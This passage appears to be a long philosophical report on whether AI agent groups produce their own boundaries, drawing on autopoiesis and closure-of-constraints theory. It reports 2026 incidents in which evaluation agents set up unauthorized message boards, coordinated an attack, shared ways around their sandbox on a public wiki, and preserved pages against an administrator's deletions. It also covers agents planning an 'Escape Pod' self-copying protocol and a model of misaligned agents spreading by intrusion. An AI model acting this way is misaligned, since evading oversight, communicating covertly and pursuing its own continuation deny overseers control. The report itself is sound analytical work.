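OpenAI's evaluation runs produced every member of this collective, but the group could still have had a membership boundary. A monastery recruits all its monks from outside and still decides who becomes one. The ten agents with ten-hour credentials could also have come from a company's servers. If the agents on the board had examined and approved newcomers, the fact that OpenAI launched them all would have made little difference to the test.

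An autopoietic group produces its own components. Recruiters could persuade only agents that were already running, which counts heavily against calling this group autopoietic. The board grew faster on July 10 and 11, when OpenAI launched more batches of agents.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that a process outside the agents' control shut many of them down. The stoppage came close to the test of switching off half of a group and watching the rest. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept working, and by July 13 an agent called CDA23 was coordinating others and promoting the use of signatures.

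The roles could therefore outlast the agents that held them, at least for a day. It is hard to tell how badly the losses hurt the group, because Hugging Face also cut off the agents' access on July 13. The survivors could have filled the gaps only with other agents that OpenAI had launched.

OpenAI also contributed to the agents' readiness to cooperate by training the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and the training rewarded this. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

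Even so, the agents created this particular organization themselves. In OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, researchers decided which agents worked together. Nobody at OpenAI appointed PHASEONE[big] or told an agent what "HOLD" meant. The agents turned a channel into a meeting place and created the roles and norms they used there. Those norms governed what participants did with shared equipment and each other's plans, but didn't specify who could participate.

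A follower of Luhmann might look for the boundary among the messages instead. Questions led to answers, which led to further questions, so in Luhmann's sense the collective did produce its own components. The agents also marked their messages with a common prefix, which set about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, apart from nearly 19 million others stored in the same place. This is a fair example of a distinction between contributions and everything else, but anyone with access could add the prefix, so it identified messages without restricting who could send them. Maturana's complaint also applies, because this account would leave out the agents that wrote the messages.

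### The agents on the German wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 4, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE wiki, a German-language site that had received twenty edits in the previous decade. The agents had timed tasks that required looking up information on the web. They were supposed to read the web without writing to it, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Their first successful post there was on May 24, and activity rose steeply on June 16.

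This group had even less of a membership boundary. The wiki was open to the public, and according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents posted using 3,700 different names they had given themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen such a name, so it was not proof of membership. Some agents also posed as the site's moderators.

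The agents tried to preserve their meeting place when a human began to dismantle it. On June 19, one agent noticed that an administrator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ", which would be among the last to go. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes the agent's notice, which told others where to look "if this page vanishes". The backup protected the agents' records and their ability to meet, but it did not keep anyone out, and the administrator could read the notice too.

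Activity stopped abruptly on June 22, the day after internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened. They could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their private reasoning, so they know less about the agents' motives than the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. They believe the two groups of agents were separate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within a week, volunteers were finding more sites where agents seemed to have gathered.

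In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often, and thinks this will help them form an "ad hoc collective". The phrase suits both groups, because each consisted of the agents that happened to find the channel and had a use for it.

### One collective or several?

The main board was neither the first nor the last place where OpenAI's agents met.

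| Meeting place | First message | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known board on OpenAI's systems | May 12 | OpenAI erased it on July 6 while repairing the system |
| German wiki | May 24 | Posting stopped on June 22, apart from some edits on July 1 and 2 |
| First known board after the repair | July 8, by 17:00 UTC | Most agents used the main board instead |
| Main board | July 8, about 23:00 UTC | Agents posted until at least July 19, and OpenAI disabled it on July 20 |

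The first message board began when an agent needed a missing file and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents that found such notes started to leave their own. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but decided not to stop the run. After heavy traffic from agents brought the system down on July 4, OpenAI replaced it and erased the messages. It resumed the evaluations on July 7, and agents had a new board in less than a day.

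Regeneration requires a survivor that regrows what it lost, as a lizard regrows its tail. Here it is hard to find anything that survived as a group. The messages were gone, the agents on the main board came from runs that started after the repair, and that board's founder did not know about the board other agents had begun a few hours earlier. This looks more like new agents of the same kind gathering for the same reasons than like the old group re-forming.

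The model itself did survive, and OpenAI had trained it while the earlier boards existed. OpenAI thinks that rewarding improvised channels in training probably made the agents in July more likely to come up with the idea of a message board. Willison raises a similar possibility about the wiki. If those agents were in training, the model might have learned where the meeting place was, and later instances would have started with that information.

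If so, one group could influence the next without leaving a message. The boards would be connected by descent, like Henrietta Lacks's cells in different laboratories, but they would not form a single collective. The agents also would not have arranged this inheritance. OpenAI's training would have passed on the habit as an unintended result of rewarding success.

The case for one lasting collective is stronger on the main board. Some time after July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages. On July 19, agents running a different research model found and used material that earlier agents had left there. The records and some of the conventions remained after the participants, and eventually the model, had changed, much as a chess club can continue after all its founders have left.

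A club's older members usually overlap with the newer ones and decide whether to admit them, but the later agents found the board for themselves. The independent investigation did not cover the period when they used it. If some of the first agents were still active and brought the newcomers into their work, it would be reasonable to speak of one collective from July 8 to July 19. If the newcomers found only old messages, they were closer to a new group that took over what the first one had left behind.

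## Can a system that runs on borrowed computers count as producing itself?

A system that runs on borrowed computers can count as producing part of itself. Its agents could regenerate their software and the credentials that determine which agents belong to the group, which may be enough for organizational closure. But unlike a cell, which makes its own machinery, they do not make the computers that run their software.

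Suppose the ten agents with ten-hour credentials pass every part of the membership test. They still depend on companies that designed and made their processors, trained their weights, supply their electricity and carry their messages, and on technicians who replace failed disks. The agents produce only the signatures that form their boundary, unlike a car factory, where a contractor built the fence. Xie's Dalek machines also build their own members, but they still rely on a host to run programs, store data and send it over a network.

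On this view, other people produced the system, so calling it self-producing gives it credit for their work. Even if the agents had made everything themselves, one could still object that their components are not molecules and do not fall apart when the agents stop working.

### Parts that wear out

Maturana restricts autopoiesis to molecular processes, including in *Autopoiesis, structural coupling and cognition*. This excludes a group held together by signatures. If the restriction were only a rule about how to use the word, one could still ask whether agents have the same organization under another name.

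Bich and Arnellos justify the restriction by arguing that autopoiesis needs components that transform one another as molecules do. A molecule made in one reaction can be an ingredient or a catalyst in the next, and it eventually breaks down. Other kinds of component would qualify if they behaved this way. Bich and Arnellos also require every component's production to be traceable to processes inside the system, so it isn't enough for the components' effects to stay inside.

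They use this standard to rule out a robot that repairs its own damage. The robot has nothing to repair until something damages it, whereas a cell always has something to repair because its components break down even when nothing disturbs it.

Software meets the first half of the standard fairly well. A compiler turns text into a program, and that program can write more text for the compiler. But programs don't break down by themselves. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, likewise observe that a computer's hardware components do not disintegrate when somebody takes the machine apart.

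The missing property is called precariousness. Bich and Arnellos quote the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who in 2009 defined a system's processes as precarious if each would run down without the organization they jointly sustain, even in otherwise identical physical conditions. A living system therefore has to keep acting or fall apart, whereas a file of weights can sit on a disk in a drawer for years and still work. Hintze reports a similar argument by De Collibus (2023), who points out that people can switch a language model off and restart it without its being "alive" or "dead".

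Di Paolo's definition of precariousness concerns dependence on the system's other processes. Power comes from the host, so a running instance does not meet the definition just because it stops when the power fails. To meet it, an agent would have to lose something it needs when the other agents stopped working and the power stayed on. The ten-hour credentials create this kind of dependence, because the group dissolves if its members stop signing, even though their programs keep running.

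Designers can therefore build precariousness into software, although it is easier to remove than a cell's. If the ten agents were free to set the expiry date on their credentials, they could choose the year 3000 and stop renewing them, whereas a bacterium cannot make its proteins last for a thousand years.

### What organisms do not make

Hintze argues that no known organism makes everything it needs. He is defending language models, which run on borrowed machines, against the charge that they are not "self-sustaining" as the Darwinian definition of life requires. All organisms need building blocks, energy, space and a suitable physics. Humans need a mate to reproduce and must eat the amino acids their bodies can't make. A virus relies on its host for building blocks, metabolism and replication machinery. Even the classic self-reproducing automata, which are patterns on a mathematical grid,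 depend on the grid's rules.

This is a good defence of self-replication. If relying on outside help disqualified a replicator, there would be no replicators.

It is less clear that the reply works for self-production, because its examples no longer support the same conclusion. A person who eats amino acids turns them into enzymes, muscle and the gut that will digest the next meal. The mate is irrelevant here, since a person's body maintains itself without one. But a virus, Hintze's best example of a replicator that depends on others, could not produce its parts from amino acids alone, because it needs the host's ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in a cell. This is why a virus fails Thompson's test for autopoiesis and doesn't count as producing itself.

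An agent on a rented server uses up electricity as a person uses up food, but it uses the processor as a virus uses a ribosome, which follows stored instructions and is then ready for the next job. Hintze compares the box, the program that runs his models' genomes, to the physics and chemistry around a cell. The comparison is fair for the box's rules, but unlike the laws of physics, a server needs maintenance, including cooling and spare parts, and someone to pay for it.

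A system can also produce itself through parts that make one another, even if no part makes itself. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition in the Evolving Universe?* (2024) points out that no molecule in a living cell catalyzes its own formation. A fair test for agents would therefore identify which of the things they rely on make one another, and would distinguish these from the rest, as one would distinguish a cell's ribosomes from its amino acids.

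### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio supply a test of this kind. They think the theory of autopoiesis left closure too vague to distinguish a cell from the many other circular chains in nature, so they separate two kinds of cause. Processes change things or use them up. Constraints channel processes without being changed by them. Suppose A turns into B in some process. Then C is a constraint on that process, at a timescale τ, if it meets two conditions:

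1. The process goes differently with C than without it.
2. The features of C that make the difference are the same at the end of τ as at the beginning.

Something counts as a constraint only relative to a particular process and timescale. Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen. Without them it would spread by diffusion, but the vessels carry it close to every cell and keep their shape as they do. Over a longer period, the body grows new vessels, so the vessels are themselves the product of a process. An enzyme changes briefly while bound to the molecules it works on, then returns to its original state when the reaction is complete.

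Most constraints wear out over longer periods, and something has to repair or replace them. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes and on the messenger RNA that carries the instructions for building it, neither of which is used up in making the enzyme. By contrast, a ball rolling down a slope does nothing to produce or maintain the slope.

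A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. It must also be impossible to split the set into two closed sets, since those would be two systems.

Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints, C₁ to C₅. Three of these, C₂, C₃ and C₄, sustain one another and make up the system. C₅ helps to produce one of the three, but none of them helps to produce C₅. The system produces C₁, which contributes nothing to it. C₁ and C₅ are both outside the system, even though it could not continue without C₅.

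El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025), in *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, call the two roles "enabling" and "dependent" and count an item as part of a living system only if it plays both. A gut bacterium is part of a person's system if the body's processes help sustain it and it helps sustain the body. If it plays only one role, it is outside the system, even though it is physically inside the body.

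The test excludes some circular chains that look self-sustaining. In the water cycle, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds, but these things turn into one another without constraining one another. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* groups candles and tornadoes with the water cycle. All three have a closed loop of processes but not necessarily a closed set of constraints.

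### The test applied to agents

A hypothetical group of agents combines several abilities from earlier examples, though no published system has all of them. Like Palisade's Qwens, the agents can install their weights and harness on another machine. They replace lost copies and renew one another's ten-hour credentials. They rent servers through a shared account that only members can use.

| What the group needs | Its role | What happens when it is lost or runs out | Result |
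|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Constraint: they shape the model's output and producing it doesn't change them | A surviving agent installs another copy | Regenerates |
| Harness | Constraint: it carries out the model's commands and starts instances | A surviving agent copies or rewrites it | Regenerates |
| Credentials | Constraint: for ten hours they determine who may use the record and the account | Three members sign a new one | Regenerates |
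| Compute | Constraint: processors carry out calculations and wear out only over years | The agents rent another machine, which a factory made | Merely obtains |
| Money | Input: the agents spend it | They have to earn or steal more | Merely obtains |
| Power | Input: the machines turn it into heat | The data centre's supplier delivers more | Only uses |

The first row includes weights that the agents copy but didn't train. A bacterium also copies a genome that it inherited and could not write from scratch. Whether the copying helps to sustain the agents is more important than whether they trained the weights.

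El-Hani and colleagues describe closure as what results when a chain of dependence folds back on itself. Palisade's chain of copies did not fold back, since no copy did anything for an earlier one. It would have if the last copy had restored the first one after a failure.

If the imagined agents restore one another, their weights, harness and credentials meet the definition of closure. The weights need the harness to copy them, and the harness needs a model to direct its repair. Both need credentials, because only members can rent a server for the next copy, and the credentials need working members to sign them. The weights, harness and credentials correspond to C₂, C₃ and C₄. The processors are C₅, because the agents need them but don't help make them. Software that the agents write for a customer is C₁.

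Renting also makes the group more precarious. A file on a drive in a drawer lasts for years, but a hosting company may wipe a server when the agents stop paying rent, so they must keep working to preserve their own weights. That seems to fit Di Paolo's definition of precariousness, because the files would disappear without the group's activity even if the hosting company and its equipment stayed the same. Bich and Arnellos could answer that the deletion comes from outside, like a dent in the robot, whereas a molecule decays on its own.

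This closed set is entirely software, so the test may be too easy. A virus may pass it too. Many viruses carry a gene for an enzyme that copies their genome, and the genome guides the production of more of the enzyme. The two sustain each other, with the host's ribosomes in the position of C₅. If that is enough for closure, closure does not show that a system produces itself the way a cell does. Montévil and Mossio allow for such cases, because they hold that every organism is closed but not every closed system is an organism.

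El-Hani and colleagues suggest measuring how open a system is by comparing the number of constraints inside the closed set with the number that only connect it to other systems. In the table, the imagined group has three inside and one outside. But the outside one, "compute", covers a processor, memory, a disk, a network, an operating system and a cooling system, and counting these separately changes the ratio from 3:1 to 3:6. El-Hani and colleagues say their idea needs more work, and the first task would be to agree on how to count.

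López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define autonomy as the internal regeneration of a system's constitutive constraints while matter and energy flow through it. Under this definition, whether agents on borrowed computers count as producing themselves depends on whether the processors are among those constraints. The agents could move to different servers in an afternoon, but that doesn't prove that the hardware is only part of their surroundings. A virus also moves from one host to another, and it still needs ribosomes that it doesn't make.

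The table therefore supports a claim of closure for the software and the membership if the copies restore one another, but not a claim that the whole working system produces itself. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, judged closure outside biology highly unlikely, and we can't refute that judgement with an imagined group.

### Six agents with bills to pay

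One experiment has tested whether agents can obtain what they need to keep running. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents memory, tools, internet access and a way to make payments, but no assigned task. Two ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a local copy of Gemma. Each use of a model reduced the agent's budget, and an agent that ran out was "dead". The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

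The underlying model keeps no memory between sessions, so each agent had to reconstruct itself from files. The agent stored what it learned in a network of linked statements and wrote short texts about how to act and who it was. It read those texts at the start of the next session and could revise them. Masumori and colleagues call this a limited loop of self-reconstruction. In the table's terms, the texts were constraints that shaped the sessions in which the agent kept renewing them.

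The researchers initially woke the agents every five minutes, and the first agent used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep. After they lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and began its self-description with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From May 9, the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. By June, sami's memory included a cluster of statements that a language model labelled "Monetization Dead Ends". Around day 79, sami published a book of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first income any of the agents had earned outside a task set by the researchers.

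Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents were much worse at finding work that would support them than at solving problems people gave them. The internet also gave them few ways to earn money, since websites ask for phone numbers and use puzzles designed to keep out machines. Humans created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested.

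Even the drive to survive came partly from outside. The agents ran on existing software whose default instructions told them not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed that clause and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply, although other changes during the run make it hard to isolate the cause. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that an ordinary artefact, such as a hammer or a thermostat, gets its purpose from a user or designer, whereas an organism's parts serve to keep the organism going. OpenLife's agents acted to keep themselves going, but people had given them their budget and their description as artificial life.

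The budget also made the agents less precarious than the word "dead" suggests, and when the agents failed to earn a living, the researchers changed the rules. Living on an allowance would not by itself count against self-production, since a kitten also lives on food it is given. But the kitten uses milk to build its own body, whereas sami's allowance paid for time on a model that Anthropic had trained and continued to run. The agents produced memories, texts and some new tools, but five of the six could not even have copied their own weights, which stayed with the companies.

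The most promising result for self-production is a plan for mutual rescue. The agents devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, which lets an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere only after the group agrees that the agent's host has died. They also set up a network in which established agents vouch for one another by signing a short fingerprint of each other's memory. Together these could turn the chain into a loop, because members would decide who counts as a member and help restore lost ones. Masumori and colleagues describe no rescue that used the protocol, and they write that they "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

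### Earning, stealing and making

If sami sold three books a day at the same price, the income could replace its allowance. It would then be more independent, because the project could continue if the researchers stopped paying, but its survival would depend on its readers. It would also still depend on Anthropic to train the model and on factories to make the chips.

A system can produce itself even if it gets something essential from elsewhere. A hermit crab produces its own body but lives in a shell that a snail made, which it may have taken from another crab. Likewise, a group of agents that rents or steals a server keeps whatever closure it has in its software, but the server does not become something the group produces. Legally owning the server, as an AI-run corporation could, would not make it one of the group's products either.

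Part of acquiring a server does count as production. Montévil and Mossio ask who produces the features that a constraint needs to do its job, and a newly acquired server may lack some of them. Agents produce those missing features when they install programs on the server and connect it to the others. They do not produce the processor's ability to calculate, and when the processor burns out, they need a replacement from a factory.

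Agents that steal computing power do not contribute to the upkeep of the machines they use. If they take over a television box, its owner pays for the electricity and may throw the box away when it slows down. Agents that pay rent from their earnings, by contrast, help a data centre to buy new processors. This suggests a way to bring the hardware into the closed set, since the processors would sustain the agents and the agents' payments would sustain the supply of processors.

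El-Hani and colleagues argue that fire can be part of a savannah ecosystem, although it isn't alive. Some savannah plants have traits that make them burn easily, so they influence how often fires occur without having to start them, and the fires lead to regrowth. By the same reasoning, agents might not need to manufacture processors, as long as they had enough influence over the supply.

One small group's rent would not have that influence, because the data centre would buy the same processors without it. Even if the agents were the centre's main customer, Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence would still be an obstacle. They discuss a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members rely on one another, but other processes come between the hunt and its contribution to keeping them alive, so their dependence on hunting is indirect and they remain separate systems.

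After the agents pay, somebody still has to order the processors, a factory has to make them, and a technician has to install them. The agents and the data centre would be two systems that rely on each other, like the hunters and the cooks. To bring the processors into their own closed set, the agents would have to take over the last steps, for example by running the machines that make the chips and replacing the processors that fail.

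## Does a self-produced boundary remove the observer's choice?

A self-produced boundary removes only part of the observer's choice. Whether a particular boundary maintains itself is a matter of fact, and an observer can get it wrong. But several such boundaries can exist in the same place, and the observer still has to choose which one to study.

The case for saying that nothing remains to be decided goes like this:

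1. A self-producing system's own processes make and maintain the boundary around it.
2. Those processes therefore fix what belongs to the system, whatever anyone thinks about it.
3. What belongs to the system is therefore the same for every observer.
4. If a system's extent is the same for every observer, it is the unit to which they should all attribute behaviour, goals and responsibility.
5. The unit of analysis is therefore objective.

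Calling a boundary "objective" could mean that it exists whether or not anyone observes it (existence), that it is the only one (uniqueness), or that it is the right one for a given question (relevance). A liver cell's membrane can be objective in the first sense without being objective in the other two. It exists without an observer, but it is not the only self-maintained boundary, because the patient's skin also encloses the cell. It is also the wrong boundary to use if a doctor wants to know whether the patient is fit to drive. The argument's first three lines support existence at most, but the fourth also requires uniqueness and relevance.

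### A world with no hidden facts

Existence is easiest to test in a world where the observer can know everything. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, is a grid of cells that are either ON or OFF. At each step, an OFF cell turns ON if exactly three of its eight neighbours are ON, and an ON cell stays ON if two or three are. Every other cell turns or stays OFF. This world has no other laws, and anyone can look up the state of any cell.

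In the Game of Life, a random starting grid usually settles into a few small patterns. The best known is the glider, which consists of five ON cells in a three-by-three square. After four steps, the same pattern reappears one cell further along the diagonal. No cell moves, and no cell is labelled as part of the glider. Since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), Beer has used the glider as a toy model of an autopoietic individual, so he has had to say where it ends.

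Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* starts with the ON cells and identifies what they need for the glider's next move, which is for all the other cells next to them to be OFF. The ON cells in turn help determine what those OFF cells do next. Since each group depends on the other, Beer counts the OFF cells as part of the glider, and they form its boundary. His *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* counts five ON cells and seventeen OFF cells in total.

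Anyone who counted only the nine cells of the square would make bad predictions. A glider can take sixteen forms at any one place, because it has two basic shapes, each with four orientations and a mirror image. On a random grid with half its cells ON, one of the nine-cell patterns should turn up at one position in 32, but the full glider at only one in 262,144. The first figure was calculated for this reference, and the second follows from Beer's formula. Nearly all the nine-cell lookalikes would break up at once because their neighbours were in the wrong state.

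In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul mapped how a glider sustains itself in any surroundings it can survive. They treated each application of the rules to a cell and its neighbours as a process, and recorded which processes make which others possible. This gave a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes contribute nothing to the rest, so they lie outside the closed part of the network. They involve "waste" cells that the glider leaves behind as it moves.

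An algorithm then rebuilt the glider's shape using only the network's processes and the links between them. This is good evidence for existence, since anyone who starts with the same network gets the same shape. However, recovering the whole shape also requires the waste processes, so the closed network and the visible glider do not match exactly at the edge.

*Simulated Autopoiesis in Liquid Automata* (2024) objects that a boundary of this kind is abstract and cannot contain the pattern or protect it from disruption. Beer's results support this objection. He tested all of the roughly 16.8 million ON/OFF combinations of the 24 cells immediately around a glider, and 99.57% were fatal to one of the glider's two basic shapes and 99.87% to the other. This is a good reason not to compare the OFF cells to a membrane, but their position is still not a matter of opinion.

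Another worry is that such boundaries are too common. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) reports that Beer also finds autopoiesis in the block, a square of four ON cells that never changes. The paper conjectures, without a formal proof, that every stable, repeating or travelling pattern in the game qualifies. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, notes that the original definition of autopoiesis admits trivial cases whose processes do not really depend on one another, so he stresses precariousness. Because a loose definition is easy to satisfy, a claim that a group of agents has its own boundary means little unless we know how strict the test was.

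### Choices that remain when everything is known

Beer knows every cell and every rule, but he still has to make decisions, such as when a glider counts as the same glider. He treats it as the same from one step to the next if the later glider lies wholly within the area that the earlier one could have influenced. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) points out that, under Beer's account of identity, an entity ceases to exist when its closure is interrupted, even if the closure then recovers, a limitation Beer acknowledges. He considers two looser rules, under which an entity survives if it keeps the potential for closure, or if closure of any kind persists.

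An observer would face the same decision with the ten agents that renew one another's ten-hour credentials. If eight of them crash and an engineer issues a credential by hand, the group can start renewing again. Under the strict rule, this is a new group. If the potential for closure is enough, it may be the old group, depending on whether that potential includes what an engineer could do. The server logs would be identical under either rule.

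López-Díaz and Gershenson treat this as a general feature of measurement. In their account, anyone who measures closure has to choose what to observe, over what period, under which disturbances and around which candidate boundary. A finding of closure is then a hypothesis about the target defined by those choices.

| Choice | For a glider | For the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| What to observe | A glider has sixteen states if its orientation and handedness matter, and two if they don't | Signatures on credentials, or every message that anyone sends |
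| Period | One shape survives 72,440 of the possible surroundings for one step, but only 2,241 for more than ten | In ten minutes there may be no renewals; in a day every credential comes up at least twice |
| Disturbances | Any change to the surrounding cells, or only changes that the game's rules would produce | The crash of one member, or of eight |
| Candidate boundary | Nine cells or twenty-two | The agents alone, or the agents and the company that runs their servers |

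The glider's figures for different periods assume that the rest of the grid is empty. Observers can get very different results without making a mistake, just by choosing different periods. The glider appears about thirty times as resilient to an observer who watches for one step as to one who watches for more than ten.

Maturana and Varela gave observers a role in their theory from the start. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* explains that, in their framework, a unity arises only when a community of observers distinguishes it in language. This seems to conflict with their claim that an autopoietic machine specifies its own boundary.

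The two claims are compatible if picking a thing out differs from making it. Gaul explains how, using the theory's distinction between structure and organization. A system's structure is all its parts with all their relations, and an organization is any selection from those relations. One structure can realize many organizations, as the same animal is this dog, a dog and a mammal. An observer selects the organization, and the facts then determine whether the structure still realizes it. If the dog dies, calling it a mammal won't keep it alive. (The distinction is not always easy to apply. McMullin, in *Foundational Principles of Autopoietic Theory Applied to the 'Game of Life'*, asked colleagues for help with it.)

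Beer writes that making the observer explicit "takes out an enormous explanatory loan", since the observer must then be explained too. He thinks Maturana and Varela do this by explaining observers as living systems that have come to use language. That would explain how observers can exist, but it doesn't determine which organization they should select when several are present.

### The stick and the arm

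Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) raise a broader challenge from research on reinforcement learning. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is measurable only relative to a reference frame. They start from four conditions for agency: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to pursue that goal. A frame is a set of commitments about how to judge each condition, and in their view those commitments are arbitrary.

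The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The person can feel and move things with the stick, so an observer could draw the person's boundary at the hand or at the end of the stick. Software allows even more choices. The boundary of a learning program could include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which course of action counts as best for the agent.

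A frame-dependent claim can still be true or false. A passenger in a moving train is at rest relative to the seat and in motion relative to the track, and both descriptions are factual. Once two observers agree on a frame, one of them can be wrong about whether the passenger is moving. Abel and colleagues also describe their argument as philosophical rather than a formal proof. Their examples show that many boundaries are plausible, but not that all are equally good.

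Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One option is to draw the boundary around whatever maintains itself. For a blind person using a stick, that puts the boundary at the hand, because the body grows and heals its arm but not the stick. This boundary follows a real difference, but adopting the rule is still a choice, and sometimes a poor one. A psychologist studying how the person detects a kerb should probably include the stick.

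Self-production would also leave the other three conditions unsettled. Abel and colleagues point out that one can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. The thermostat's casing would not show whether that description is useful, even if the thermostat had produced the casing itself.

### Team, board, lineage and company

Even with gliders, a boundary cell doesn't always belong to only one individual. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* includes a case in which two gliders travel side by side with overlapping boundaries. The OFF cells in the overlap belong to both gliders, and no further fact about those cells would assign them to just one.

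After their first encounter, the two gliders stay together and in contact, but each does exactly what it would have done by itself. Removing one would not stop the other, so neither sustains the pair. An observer can describe the two as a formation, like two cars that happen to keep the same speed, but the formation has no closure of its own, so it is not a third individual.

AI agents could have boundaries that both overlap and nest. Suppose a company runs sixty agents in six teams of ten, and each team issues its own credentials, which last ten hours. The teams use a shared board to agree on who changes which part of the product. To post there, a team needs a weekly pass signed by four of the six teams. The teams need these passes for the same reason that the ten agents need their credentials. Human staff pay for the servers and repair the board's software, and the agents' work earns the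 money that pays the staff.

| Candidate | What maintains the boundary | Does the candidate maintain it? |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Three members sign each credential | Yes |
| The board, meaning all six teams | Four teams sign each weekly pass | Yes |
| A lineage, meaning one agent and the successors that inherit its notes | Nothing; the earlier agents get no help from the later ones | No |
| The company with its staff | Managers renew contracts and accounts, and the agents' earnings pay the managers | Yes, if the business would fail without this control |

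This invented company contains at least three kinds of boundary that pass the existence test. The real message boards of 2026 would not provide a similar example, because they admitted every agent. If one agent works for two teams and signs credentials in both, the teams overlap as the gliders do. An investigator counting self-bounded systems could correctly find six teams, one board or one company.

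The company example also shows that the test for membership boundaries doesn't specify which group to test. When a company issued the ten agents' credentials, the agents failed the conditions on production and repair. But if the candidate is the agents together with the company's staff, the issuer is a member, and the larger group may pass. An observer therefore has to choose the candidate before testing whether it produces its own boundary.

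One could restore uniqueness with a rule. For example, Montévil and Mossio do not count a set of constraints as one system if it splits into two closed sets. A simpler rule would always pick the smallest self-maintaining unit, but a doctor who followed it would have to count each cell as a system and could not count the patient as one. Picking the largest would mean counting the company instead of the team, and perhaps the economy that supplies the company instead of either. Such rules can make everyone's counts agree, but the agreement comes from people adopting the same rule.

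So the prosecutor and the engineer who investigate a swarm should agree about each boundary, but they need not count the same ones. The engineer may need to know which team's credentials failed, while the prosecutor may care about the company that deployed all six teams. Neither is mistaken, and learning that a team really does maintain itself would not settle which inquiry it belongs to.

### Choosing a description doesn't invent the facts

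Choosing a description does not invent what it describes, and this is the best reply to the view that boundaries are just a way of talking. A surveyor can choose whether to map rivers or roads, and at what scale, and still put a river in the wrong valley. The measured length of an island's coast depends on how finely the surveyor follows the inlets, but the island is surrounded by water on a map of any reasonable scale.

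López-Díaz and Gershenson draw a test of this kind from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who holds that a property has a good claim to be real if people can detect or derive it in several independent ways. They apply the test to organizational closure in general, arguing that theories of life with different origins and mathematics repeatedly arrive at the idea of a system that produces its own constraints. That convergence supports closure as a concept. To support a claim about a particular group of agents, researchers would have to find the same boundary in that group by several independent methods.

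Observers could record which of the ten agents sign credentials, whose entries the others accept, and whose removal slows the work. If all three measures pick out the same ten agents over a day, a week and a month, the boundary probably doesn't depend on a single method of observation. The household swarm that broke into a contractor's network would do badly on this test, because grouping its agents by model, by memory and by shared effort gives three different boundaries.

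The ten agents accept an entry only after checking its author's credential. As long as those checks work, the first two measures are bound to agree, so their agreement means little. Testing which agents' removal slows the work is more informative, because an agent without a credential could turn out to matter a great deal.

Critics can also ask who decides which choices are reasonable. If researchers discard every period in which the boundary doesn't appear, they will always find it stable. This objection has a partial answer, because the system itself limits which choices are reasonable. Credentials that last ten hours can't show any decay in ten minutes, so an observer who wants to know whether the members maintain them has to watch for at least ten hours. The credentials' lifetime sets that minimum, though the observer still chooses to look for maintenance.

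Passing this test would be good evidence that a boundary exists, but it would not show that it is the only one, since a team and the board it belongs to could both pass.

### Predicting growth with a stipulated unit

Some questions don't need a self-produced boundary. Crawley and Tanaka ask when a population of misaligned agents that break into computers would shrink and when it would take off. They stipulate that the unit to count is an active AI system, with its model, tools, memory and budget, that can help to add further units. Under this definition, recruiting an agent that is already running adds a unit, but copying weights to a disk doesn't until the copy is running and able to take part.

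In the model, all N units collaborate on one attempt at a time to add more units. The population then changes according to

τ · dN/dt = N · [κ · p(N) − μ]

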